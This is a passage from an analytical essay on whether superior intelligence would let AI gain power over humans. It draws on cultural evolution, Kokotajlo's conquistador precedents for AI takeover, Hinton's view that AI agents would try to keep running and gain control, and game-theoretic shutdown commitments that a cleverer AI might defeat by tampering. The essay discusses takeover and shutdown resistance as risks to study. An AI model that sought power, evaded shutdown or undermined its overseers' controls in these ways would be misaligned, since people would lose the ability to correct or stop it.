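These are good objections, and Tasmania is a weak example. But they don't refute the more general claim that people depend on inherited knowledge. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak, and nobody thinks this was because they had stopped needing it.

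Boyd and colleagues think people need surprisingly little reasoning to build up such knowledge. A boy who notices that his uncle's bow shoots further than his own can copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited. He gets a better bow even if only the plaiting mattered and he has no idea why. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy every step an adult takes, including the pointless ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip those. The chimpanzees are more efficient in the experiment, but the children would do better with a recipe whose steps matter for reasons nobody can see.

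One of their own examples suggests a larger role for reasoning. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to keep his kayak on course while he aimed a gun. Trailing a line behind it didn't work, so he fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude versions and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and these turned out to work. Luck and copying were important, but Reimer had also identified a problem, tried a solution, rejected it and borrowed a better idea from a different kind of boat, which is a fair description of intelligence.

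### Alice and Bob

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2022) makes the case for culture by comparing Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob can get drinks from across the oceans, as well as furniture, electronics and almost any information he wants. Much of his power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. He also benefits from better coordination. The most Alice might have is an occasional meeting of several tribes to trade, while Bob has banks and the internet.

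Grace concludes that individual intelligence is not the source of human power, and is clearly right that it does not explain the difference between Alice and Bob. But Alice and Bob are both human, so comparing them cannot show how much either owes to having a human mind. Testing that would require putting a nonhuman animal in Bob's surroundings. A chimpanzee in his house would be warm and well fed, but it could not order a drink from abroad or follow the news. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried something similar, raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to use a spoon and obey instructions, but she never learned to talk.

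Bob's power is also mostly the power to live comfortably. As an individual, he has hardly any power over gorillas, and a genius in his place would also have hardly any. A society with mining companies, roads and wildlife laws has a great deal of power over them. Grace therefore thinks an AI would have to match a society, not just a clever person, to gain comparable power.

### The long delay

The timing of human dominance also counts against the simplest version of the premise. Fossils of *Homo sapiens* with brains of roughly modern size date back about 300,000 years. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, so humans spent more than 95% of their history as hunter-gatherers, without cities, metal or livestock. The total weight of people and their domesticated mammals has grown about fivefold since the 1850s, too quickly for any change in the human brain to explain.

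But humans already had significant power before farming. Boyd and colleagues note that people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and that no other land vertebrate has ever had so large a range. If hunters caused most of the extinctions of large animals, they caused many of them before farming began. The brain may also have kept evolving after *Homo sapiens* first appeared. The earliest *Homo sapiens* skulls were about as large as modern ones but longer and less round, and they gradually took on their present shape, which may or may not have affected how people thought.

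A long delay would also be expected if knowledge builds on itself. If the stock of knowledge doubles every 10,000 years, then however long this has gone on, half of what people know was added in the last 10,000 years, and an observer at almost any earlier date would have seen very little change. Climate probably slowed progress too. It swung sharply during the ice age, and once it settled, people in several parts of the world independently took up farming within a few thousand years.

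The delay shows that a human brain isn't enough to make a species dominant quickly, but dominance may still require something like one. Chimpanzees and their ancestors have not developed farming in the millions of years since they split from the human line.

### Cooperation and hands

Cooperation clearly contributes to human power. Eradicating the screwworm from North America took factory workers, pilots, veterinarians and ranchers in several countries, most of whom never met. Chimpanzee communities seldom have more than about 150 members, and they tend to treat strangers as enemies.

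Large-scale cooperation isn't enough by itself to explain human power. Ant colonies can have millions of members, and some species farm fungus or keep aphids for their sugary secretions. But ants inherit these arrangements biologically and can't decide to adopt new ones. People can create new arrangements because they have language, promises, contracts and money, all of which they have to learn. Cooperation is therefore hard to treat as a rival explanation to intelligence and culture, since people need both to cooperate on that scale.

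The human body must also be part of the explanation. Dolphins have large brains and learn from one another, but they live in water and have flippers, so they cannot light a fire or make a spear. Humans who were just as clever but had no hands would probably have little power over anything. Hands are far from enough, though. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and have hands good enough for sticks and stones, and they did better than children at using the stick in Herrmann's experiment.

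Physical ability matters less to someone who can get other people to do physical work. A general doesn't need to be strong, and a mine owner doesn't need to dig. A machine that people were willing to obey, or that could pay them, would have a similar advantage, which dolphins lack.

### Leopards, ravens and large brains

Humans and gorillas are only one pair of species. If power generally rose with intelligence, other clever animals should have power over the less clever ones around them. The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions without dominating them. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter, but they don't reshape the landscape to suit themselves, and leopards sometimes kill them. Elephants likewise don't dominate moths, and ravens have little power over other birds despite their high intelligence scores.

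The general rule that the smarter species wins is therefore false, and the evidence fits a threshold better. A species above the threshold can keep adding to what it knows, so its power grows without its brain needing to grow. Commenters on the essay suggested several possible markers of the threshold, including teaching across generations, weapons that reach farther than teeth and claws, and food storage. Humans are the only living species above it, so nobody can check these suggestions against a second case.

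Brains may still help animals to survive alongside people. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (2022) compares mammals that died out during the late-Quaternary extinctions with relatives that survived. Larger bodies made extinction more likely and larger brains made it less likely. Body size and brain size together were a better explanation of which species survived than body size alone.

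A study of 474 living mammal species seems to contradict this. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (2016), Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that species with large brains for their body size were more at risk of extinction. They used path analysis, a statistical method that separates direct effects from indirect ones. Larger brains went with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, which made species more vulnerable. The researchers found no direct benefit from a larger brain to offset this, even when they looked at different kinds of threat.

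Both results can be right, because a large brain has an advantage and a drawback. An animal that learns quickly may avoid hunters or find new food when the climate changes, but large-brained animals tend to breed slowly. The advantage seems to have mattered more in the earlier extinctions. The drawback may matter more today, because learning gives some protection against hunters with spears but very little against the destruction of habitat. The studies also measure different things. One looks at which species died out, and the other at which living species are threatened, all of which survived the earlier extinctions. The modern evidence is mixed, since the 2022 paper cites other studies that link large brains to a lower risk of extinction among living birds and mammals.

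Whichever effect is larger today, brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, and these studies examine how well animals survive human power rather than whether they have power of their own. Elephants have the largest brains of any land animal, but they depend on people to stop poachers.

### What culture requires of a mind

Culture is a much weaker objection to the premise if culture itself depends on unusual minds. Chimpanzees learn from one another, but Boyd and colleagues find no convincing case in which another species has gradually built up complex behaviour that its members could not learn alone. Gua, a chimpanzee, lived in a house full of human tools and talk but acquired very little of it. Something about human minds lets people take in what others know, and the children's score of 86% on social learning, against 10% for the chimpanzees, probably reflects part of this ability.

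A small difference in how accurately a species passes on knowledge could have a large effect on how much it accumulates. Suppose that each generation discovers *k* useful things and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge levels off at *k*/(1 − *r*). If a species passes on half of what it knows, it never has more than twice what one generation can discover. At 90% the limit is ten times what one generation can discover, and at 99% it is a hundred times. Two equally inventive species could therefore end up with very different amounts of knowledge if one copies more accurately. Real cultures are more complicated, but this is one way for a threshold to arise without a dramatic change in the brain.

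Learning from others may also have made individuals better at solving problems alone. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean orangutans, a closely related species that is less sociable in the wild. This fits the idea that animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to be more intelligent in general. The study compared only two species, which may differ for other reasons. But if the idea is right, asking whether humans owe their power to intelligence or to culture is partly a mistake, because each helped to produce the other.

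AI also doesn't have to build a culture from nothing. Developers train language models on an enormous share of what people have written, so the models begin with much of what Bob has and Alice lacked. Like people, they largely inherit their abilities. One comment on the essay about leopards describes a hypothetical person in 1950 who has the computing power and code for a modern language model but can't get it to do very much without the internet to train it on.

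Grace accepts this reply in part. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans both at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating, which would put them in an even stronger position than the argument from individual intelligence implies. But people also inherit much that nobody writes down. They copy habits, learn from watching others, and use factories that embody knowledge the owners may not have. Franklin's men, for example, died despite having an extensive library. Grace expects AI systems to be able to learn from these sources too if people give them the same opportunities, but people might not. Individuals also draw power from a society through employment, pay and legal rights, and people might refuse to give AI systems these as well.

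### Ngo and Yudkowsky on chimpanzees

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated what separates humans from chimpanzees. They agreed that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but disagreed about whether the history of humans gives reason to expect AI to become powerful suddenly.

Ngo thinks human and chimpanzee brains probably work in much the same way, because they are so similar and the two lines separated so recently in evolutionary terms. The main differences he lists are that humans have bigger brains, have a range of small adaptations that make them better at cultural learning, such as the attention babies pay to language, and grow up in a rich culture. In his view, chimpanzees have a reasonable amount of general intelligence but did not evolve to apply it to the skills that matter in an economy. He predicts that chimpanzees with the human adaptations for learning and cooperation, raised in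 an equally rich culture, could do many manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He calls the results from chimpanzees raised by humans, such as Washoe, who learned some sign language, "moderately impressive, although still very uncertain".

If Ngo is right, humans made a sudden leap because they began to accumulate culture, which can happen only once. AI systems have human culture from the start of their training, so they would have no such leap ahead. Later in his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had once found the human example a fairly compelling reason to expect a sudden rise in AI, but looking at the details had made him less convinced. He also argued that AI's effects would be smoother because humans would fill in for whatever AI could not yet do. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn from.

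Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages that humans lacked. He said that human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas it might be possible to run more and more of an AI. He accepted that culture was a threshold in human history, but argued that complicated histories tend to contain thresholds, so people should expect some in the history of AI too, even if nobody can say in advance what they will be. He suggested that Ngo's view seems simpler only because people don't yet know how AI will develop.

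He would not describe in detail what he thinks separates human minds from those of chimpanzees, because he thought a correct account of what current AI lacks would help people build dangerous AI, and he did not want to win the argument with an incorrect one. This policy may be sincere and even sensible, but it leaves others with little to assess. Ngo's account makes predictions that could in principle be tested, and it fits the evidence from the toddlers and the lost kayaks well. It is weaker as a forecast, because even if culture can't give AI a second leap, something else might. A comment on Ngo's draft by Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, contains a plausible candidate. Shulman pointed out that a small fall in the error rate can have a very large effect on long chains of reasoning. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake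 about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, this rises to about 90%.

In another comment in the exchange, the AI researcher Beth Barnes suggested that humans may be about the least intelligent species that could accumulate culture at all. A species that became barely able to do so would begin to transform its surroundings before evolution made it more intelligent. If this happened, there is no reason to think that human minds are close to the best possible for accumulating culture.

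### The premise that remains

The evidence supports the view that humans have great power over other species because they can learn from one another very accurately, reason about causes they cannot see and organize themselves for new purposes, and because many generations used these abilities to build up knowledge, tools and institutions. These abilities count as intelligence in the sense used here, since they make people better at predicting what will happen and finding ways to achieve their goals. Hands were also needed, at least to begin with. The premise fails if it means that humans dominate other species because each of them can outthink an ape, since Alice could do that and still had to spend the day fetching water.

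In this form the premise still applies to machines, but being cleverer than any single person would not be enough to give an AI a position like humanity's. The AI would also have to draw on what people have accumulated, and add to it or use it better than organized groups of people can.

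## Whether the smarter party wins among intelligent beings

Gorillas had no warning that humans were becoming dangerous, but people have worried about machines since Butler's 1863 letter, and they can pass laws, guard computers and act together in ways no ape can. The premise that a large enough advantage in intelligence would also give power over humans therefore needs evidence about opponents who can anticipate a rival. Human societies provide some, as do cases where a less capable party gets its way with a more capable one.

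### Intelligence and income

The cleverest people do fairly well on average, but they don't consistently hold the best positions, as we would expect if intelligence easily turned into power. In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, Strenze (2007) combined studies that measured people's intelligence and followed their education, jobs and income. He found that intelligence was a powerful predictor of success, but not an overwhelmingly better one than school grades or parents' social position. The link was weakest for income, with a correlation of about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Jay Zagorsky, whose results appear in a Macmillan textbook figure, followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of 0.30 between intelligence test scores and income. Squaring that correlation shows that about 9% of the differences in income are associated with differences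 in test scores.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their cognitive ability scores from a compulsory military test. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that roughly one person in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were also unrelated to ability.

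One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and social background probably explain much of who reaches the top. The university also notes that the data cover only men in Sweden and measure only cognitive skills. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* disputes the plateau, finding that the relation between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at the earnings of able people or the ability of high earners.

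Even an undisputed plateau would reveal little about superintelligence, because these studies include only humans. A correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Suppose intelligence and income correlate at 0.3, and each extra unit of intelligence adds the same amount of income. If intelligence varied ten times as widely and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 3/√(9 + 0.91), or about 0.95. Nobody knows whether the gains would stay that steady, and the Swedish plateau is a reason for doubt. But a weak correlation among people is compatible with a huge effect across a wider range, such as one that includes chimpanzees.

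The people in these studies also live under laws. A brilliant Swede who tried to seize his neighbours' houses would fail because the police and courts together are far more capable than he is. This is good evidence that organized people can restrain a clever individual, but much weaker evidence that they could restrain something that outperformed the police and courts.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

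The Spanish conquests show how a small group can gain power over a large, organized society without being more intelligent. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Impacts, 2020) treats the conquests as precedents for how an AI might take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor received him there, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to rule through him until the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out. Cortés made the final assault in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so around 99% of his army was native. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised the emperor that he came in peace and captured him at their meeting.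 The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons.

Kokotajlo thinks technology was important but not enough to explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He also credits the conquerors' strategic and diplomatic skill, which he attributes mainly to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall agrees that Cortés was following an established routine, including the capture of local rulers. But Restall gives more weight to epidemics, divisions among the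 native peoples and steel swords.

A comment on Kokotajlo's essay argues that disease was decisive. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killing the emperor and his successor and setting off a civil war. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such takeovers might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who had no plague or civil war to help him.

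Albuquerque is not a close parallel, however, because he took ports that ships could supply rather than an empire. He also failed to take Aden in 1513. Disease probably explains much of the scale and permanence of the American conquests, but it killed Cortés's allies too, so it does not fully explain how he assembled a winning coalition. The conquistadors' reputation for cunning comes largely from their own writings. In *The Aztec Empire*, a student history paper, Gardiner warns that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they fought. The Tlaxcalans, who were old enemies of the Aztecs, joined Cortés and could reasonably have thought that they were using him.

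Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, but there were notable failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520 when Narváez came to arrest him, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida. Four are known to have survived. Their weapons and background were similar to those of Cortés's men, but they found no empire whose ruler they could capture and no large army of allies.

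The conquests are therefore evidence against the hope that people are safe because they can foresee a rival and organize. The Aztecs had laws and armies, and watched Cortés approach for months, but many of their subjects and neighbours had reasons to help him. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a conflict between groups of humans, in which the winners' AI advisers gradually become the real rulers. He concedes that no AI would have experience of conquest and guesses that superior intelligence could make up for this. That guess is the weakest step in the comparison, since he attributes much of the Spaniards' skill to experience, although an AI could have read about every earlier conquest.

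### Babies, employers and parasites

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects capable AI agents to try to keep running and gain more control, and he doubts that people can remain dominant over them. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on a Las Vegas speech in which Hinton said that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model people have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him as asking for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". Hinton expects that most such AIs would keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want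 people to die.

The baby gets its way because its mother already wants it to live. Crying alerts her to a problem and is hard to ignore, but it would have little effect on an adult who did not care. This concern evolved in mothers over millions of years, and developers would have to produce it in a machine by some other means. The baby also has less control than Hinton suggests. It can get fed at night, but it cannot refuse a vaccination or decide where to live.

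Hinton accepts that AI will be more powerful than people and proposes changing its goals. If this worked, people could be safe and well cared for but still disempowered, and unlike babies, who grow up and take over from their mothers, they would stay disempowered.

Hinton's claim that there is only one model seems too strong, because employers offer another. A hospital owner who cannot remove an appendix can still direct the surgeons who do, because the surgeons need salaries, the owner can replace them, and courts will enforce the contract. Expertise can bring little power under such arrangements. In July 1945, about 70 scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb signed a petition, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, urging the American president to limit its use. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following month.

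Experts can nonetheless exploit their employers, who often cannot tell whose interests an expert's advice serves. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. Employers respond with audits, second opinions and pay that depends on results. These methods work best when the auditor is about as capable as the expert and does not side with him. They also require someone other than the expert to enforce the rules. Egypt's sultans relied for protection on the Mamluks, elite soldiers they had bought as enslaved boys and trained, and had little protection against the Mamluks themselves. In 1250 Mamluks killed the sultan, and Mamluk rulers then held Egypt for more than 250 years.

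A parasite can influence its host without any intelligence. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled organism that reproduces sexually only in cats. Infected rats become less afraid of the smell of cats, which probably makes them easier to catch. Natural selection produced this effect over many generations, and a rat cannot work out what is happening to it.

Humans can sometimes work out how a parasite operates, and a host that understands this can often defeat it. Guinea worm, whose larvae people swallow in pond water, infected about 3.5 million people a year in the mid-1980s. Health workers taught villagers to filter their water and to keep infected people out of ponds, and recorded human cases have fallen below twenty a year. Likewise, anyone who hoped to manage a superintelligence through a weakness it had not noticed would have to expect it to notice eventually.

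### The game of chicken

A weaker party can also gain an advantage by making itself unable to back down. Game theorists illustrate this with the game of chicken. Ann and Ben drive straight at each other, and whoever swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. In each cell of the table, the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
|---|---|---|
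| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Ann does best by driving straight if Ben is going to swerve, and by swerving if he is going to drive straight. Now suppose Ben pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ann is watching. He can no longer swerve, so she has to, and he wins. Being cleverer than Ben doesn't help her at this point, and he is relying on her to understand that he can't swerve.

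If *p* is the probability that Ben drives straight, Ann's average payoff is −*p* if she swerves and 1 − 11*p* if she doesn't. She should swerve whenever *p* is greater than 1/10, so Ben needs only a modest reputation for recklessness. North Korea's nuclear weapons similarly help deter the United States, whose economy is hundreds of times larger.

People could try the same thing with an AI, such as by setting its computers to shut down automatically if it disobeyed. But commitment works only if the opponent sees it, believes it and has something to lose. A cleverer driver could throw out her own steering wheel first, or tamper with Ben's car the night before. The threat would also become less believable as hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on AI, because carrying it out would hurt people more. Unlike gorillas, humans do have a threat to make, but they would have to keep it working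 against an opponent that might be better at planning.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say the argument moves too quickly from what AI could do (its capability) to what it would be in a position to do (its power). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, and that greater capability could lead to greater power, and greater power to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence mostly treat the gain in power as hard to prevent and try to make sure that AI has good goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather prevent AI from gaining dangerous power, through monitoring, limits on what it can access and other safeguards.

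They also dispute the comparison with animals. Like Grace, they credit human power to accumulated knowledge and tools, and they count AI as another tool. They don't think AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. They make an exception for chess, where speed matters so much that a human partner adds almost nothing, but they argue that human limitations matter much less in most other areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, where much of the error is unavoidable, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

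Scott Alexander, a blogger and another co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan answered that he had missed their point, because they attribute human ability to tools and training rather than biology. They think fairly simple tools already let expert teams extract almost all the available information. They also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

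This is a strong reply to the view that intelligence automatically brings power. An AI with no money, no machines and nobody willing to act for it could do very little. But the comparison with people who use AI assumes that the AI is helping them. If it worked against them, they would have to rely on their own abilities or on other AI systems, which might not be trustworthy. The prediction about persuasion is also less reassuring than it sounds. Cortés did not have to persuade the Tlaxcalans to act against their interests, because they already wanted to defeat the Aztecs.

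Critics doubt that people would keep the limits in place. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will speed up the use of AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks what will be left for people if machines take over mental work, as they earlier took over much physical work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect most of the remaining work to consist of specifying tasks and supervising AI. They think market forces will encourage this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety record and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They acknowledge that social media went differently, partly because its harms are much harder to trace to a product. A gradual transfer of decisions to AI seems closer to the social media case. They also leave military AI out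 of their analysis, although weapons are one of the most direct routes to power over people.

A distinction Kapoor and Narayanan make in a May 2026 post limits how much comfort their theory offers. New technology usually changes the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganize their work, but an attacker does not have to go through this process to cause harm. They are discussing people who misuse AI, and their answer is to strengthen defences throughout society. An AI seeking power for itself could often be in the attacker's position too.

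The premise therefore holds only if the AI can turn its abilities into money, machines or human help. People could refuse to give any of these to an AI they saw as a rival, but they are more likely to provide them to one that seems useful. Each decision to do so could make sense to the company or government involved, just as joining Cortés made sense to the Tlaxcalans.

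## How far AI could exceed human abilities

Cortés had the same kind of mind as the people he conquered. The premise that AI can gain a large enough advantage over humans is about a much wider gap, like the one between humans and gorillas. Humans might be far from the limits of what any mind can do, or so close that even a very advanced AI would be only somewhat better than they are. For a long time the only evidence came from theories about brains and computers, but researchers can now also test AI systems.

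### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished there. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, and Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. The guide compares the three forms to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

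AI might think faster than humans because electronics are faster than neurons. A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer chip goes through about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as many. A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, though, because the brain's 86 billion or so neurons all work at once, and a computer may need a huge number of steps to match what they do in a moment.

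But a much smaller advantage would still matter. A speaker for Big Think imagines an AI that is no smarter than the ten smartest people but works a billion times faster. Whenever someone talking to it paused for a second, each of the ten would have 32 years to think. The figure of a billion is arbitrary, but even at a thousand times human speed, an hour-long meeting would give the AI about six weeks to think.

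AIs would become numerous through copying. Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, that each copy of a machine could start with everything its predecessors had learned. A firm that wants a second programmer as good as its best one may search for years, but it could copy an AI programmer in minutes. Ngo adds in *AGI safety from first principles* that such copies could learn from one another and improve the way AIs are trained.

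Quality of thinking is the hardest advantage to predict, though Bostrom thought it might matter more than speed or memory. A million chimpanzees would probably not arrive at quantum theory in a thousand years, and making them think faster wouldn't help. If an AI were ahead of humans in the same way, humans could not catch up by assigning more people to a problem.

Speed and numbers help with different tasks. According to the guide, someone who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. But ten people can proofread ten books in the time it takes one person to proofread one. Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast enough researcher might work out how to build a better mind.

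Technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in his blog The Technium that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions, and that none of these dimensions is infinite. He is right that no single scale exists, but humans still surpass gorillas at planning, language and toolmaking, the abilities that gave humans power. AI could also far exceed human abilities even if every dimension has a limit, as long as those limits are well above the human level.

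### A million copies for a year

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI that is as good as a capable human researcher and thinks ten times as fast. In one year the copies do

1,000,000 × 10 × 1 year = 10 million person-years of thinking.

The copies also don't sleep. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the total comes to more than 40 million working years. By comparison, the world has roughly nine million full-time researchers. The speed and the number of copies are plausible, since chatbots already write much faster than people can type and AI companies serve hundreds of millions of users. It is more doubtful that each copy would be as good as a capable researcher over months of work.

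Thinking is only part of most projects, however. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, of which researchers spend four on thinking and planning and six on trials with patients. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, that part takes about five months, and the drug still takes 6.4 years. If AI does it a million times faster, the drug takes six years. In general, if thinking takes up a share *s* of a project's time and AI does it *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

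1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, this can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*), which for the drug is about 1.7.

More copies of an AI could plan more clinical trials at once, but they could not find out in a month how patients will be doing in five years. Factories cause similar delays, because even a brilliant chip design is useless until somebody builds a plant that can make it, which usually takes years.

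Missing data can hold up research too. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on quantum computing and AI, notes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that science depends on a great many facts that people have to observe, some of them over long periods. If nobody has ever recorded how a drug affects people with a certain rare gene, a million copies of an AI that have read the same medical journals may be unable to work it out. The copies may also share blind spots, in which case checking one another's work won't reveal the mistakes they all tend to make.

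Ten million extra researchers might also achieve less than one would expect from their number. In a comment on the guide, Phil Goetz says he found that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organized, because scientists cannot read or absorb most of what their colleagues produce. Another commenter, who works on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thinks that researchers make the easy discoveries first. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but within years a publishable result could require stacking flawless sheets of material in exactly the right position.

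Goetz's figures depend on his own lists of important advances, so the size of the fall is doubtful, but both explanations are plausible. Copies of an AI that could share memories might overcome much of the problem of absorbing one another's work. But they would still run out of easy discoveries, and sooner than people would.

Experiments would still cause delays, but better thinking can reduce the need for them. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If the copies chose candidates so well that three in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would yield three times as many successful drugs, even if each trial took as long as it does now. Robots could also collect data faster than people do. Nielsen expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones, which seems the most reasonable view.

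Mathematics, programming and finding security flaws in software mostly take thinking time and involve hardly any physical work, so ten million person-years would achieve much more in these fields than in medicine. An AI that was no faster than people at curing diseases could still have an enormous advantage at breaking into computers.

### Deutsch on the limits of understanding

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that nothing could ever surpass humans the way humans surpass gorillas (*Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch, 2019). He does not deny that machines could think. Any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch holds that the brain is such a computer. He concludes that people can think anything an AI can think, subject only to limits of speed and memory, which technology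 can remove. People have been extending their memories with writing for thousands of years.

An AI might still have ideas that people could never grasp, however much memory they had. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch calls the idea of a realm only superhumans could explain "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". In his view, the ability to create explanations is general, so a mind that has it can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He thinks humans acquired this ability in a single jump and that an AI would too, though he calls this a guess.

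The part about computers is sound, but it doesn't establish the part about understanding. One commenter says that, with unlimited time and paper, he could calculate an absurdly large number step by step without understanding the result in any useful sense. Another replies that Deutsch never equated calculating with explaining. That is a fair defence, but the claim that humans can understand everything remains unproven. It would also be hard to test, because no human could give an example of an idea that no human can have.

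Even if the claim is true, speed makes a great difference in practice. The chess program Stockfish can examine about ten million positions a second on a good desktop computer. A person could do the same calculations with a pencil and find the same move. But working without sleep at one position a minute, they would need 19 years to match one second of the program's work.

Deutsch answers that whatever speeds up AI will speed up human thought too. But engineers can add chips to a data centre today, and nobody knows how to add them to a brain so that it thinks faster. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel likewise questioned whether people could easily expand the brain's speed and memory. Technology might eventually cancel an AI's advantage, but the AI could do a great deal before then.

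Memory poses a similar problem, because a theory might have more interacting parts than a person can keep in mind. Notes help only so much, since the reader still has to take them in a few at a time. A commenter in the discussion compares himself with a child in kindergarten who could have learned to carry out each step of the mathematics behind computer chips without understanding why. He accepts that he might come to understand anything with enough additions to his brain, but says his improved self couldn't explain it to him as he is now.

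Deutsch's examples are also less reassuring than his conclusion. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone changed its neurons in enough detail. If so, apes lack only the right program, but their potential to run it has not protected them. Deutsch also believes that prehistoric people had fully human minds for a very long time but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. A band of those people would have had no chance against a modern army. He may be right that AI cannot become different in kind from people, but it could still become powerful enough to defeat them just as decisively.

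Deutsch's doubts about how developers build AI are a bigger problem for the premise. Programmers have improved chess programs by restricting them more tightly to moves that serve a fixed goal. Deutsch thinks a general intelligence instead needs the freedom to consider any idea and change its own goals. He expects a mind forced to serve one goal to do badly at unexpected problems, and concludes that developers will have to stop training programs to meet testable objectives. If he is right, a superintelligence with a single fixed goal may be impossible. But companies have kept training AI on such objectives since 2019, and it has become much better at unfamiliar problems.

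### One genius against a whole society

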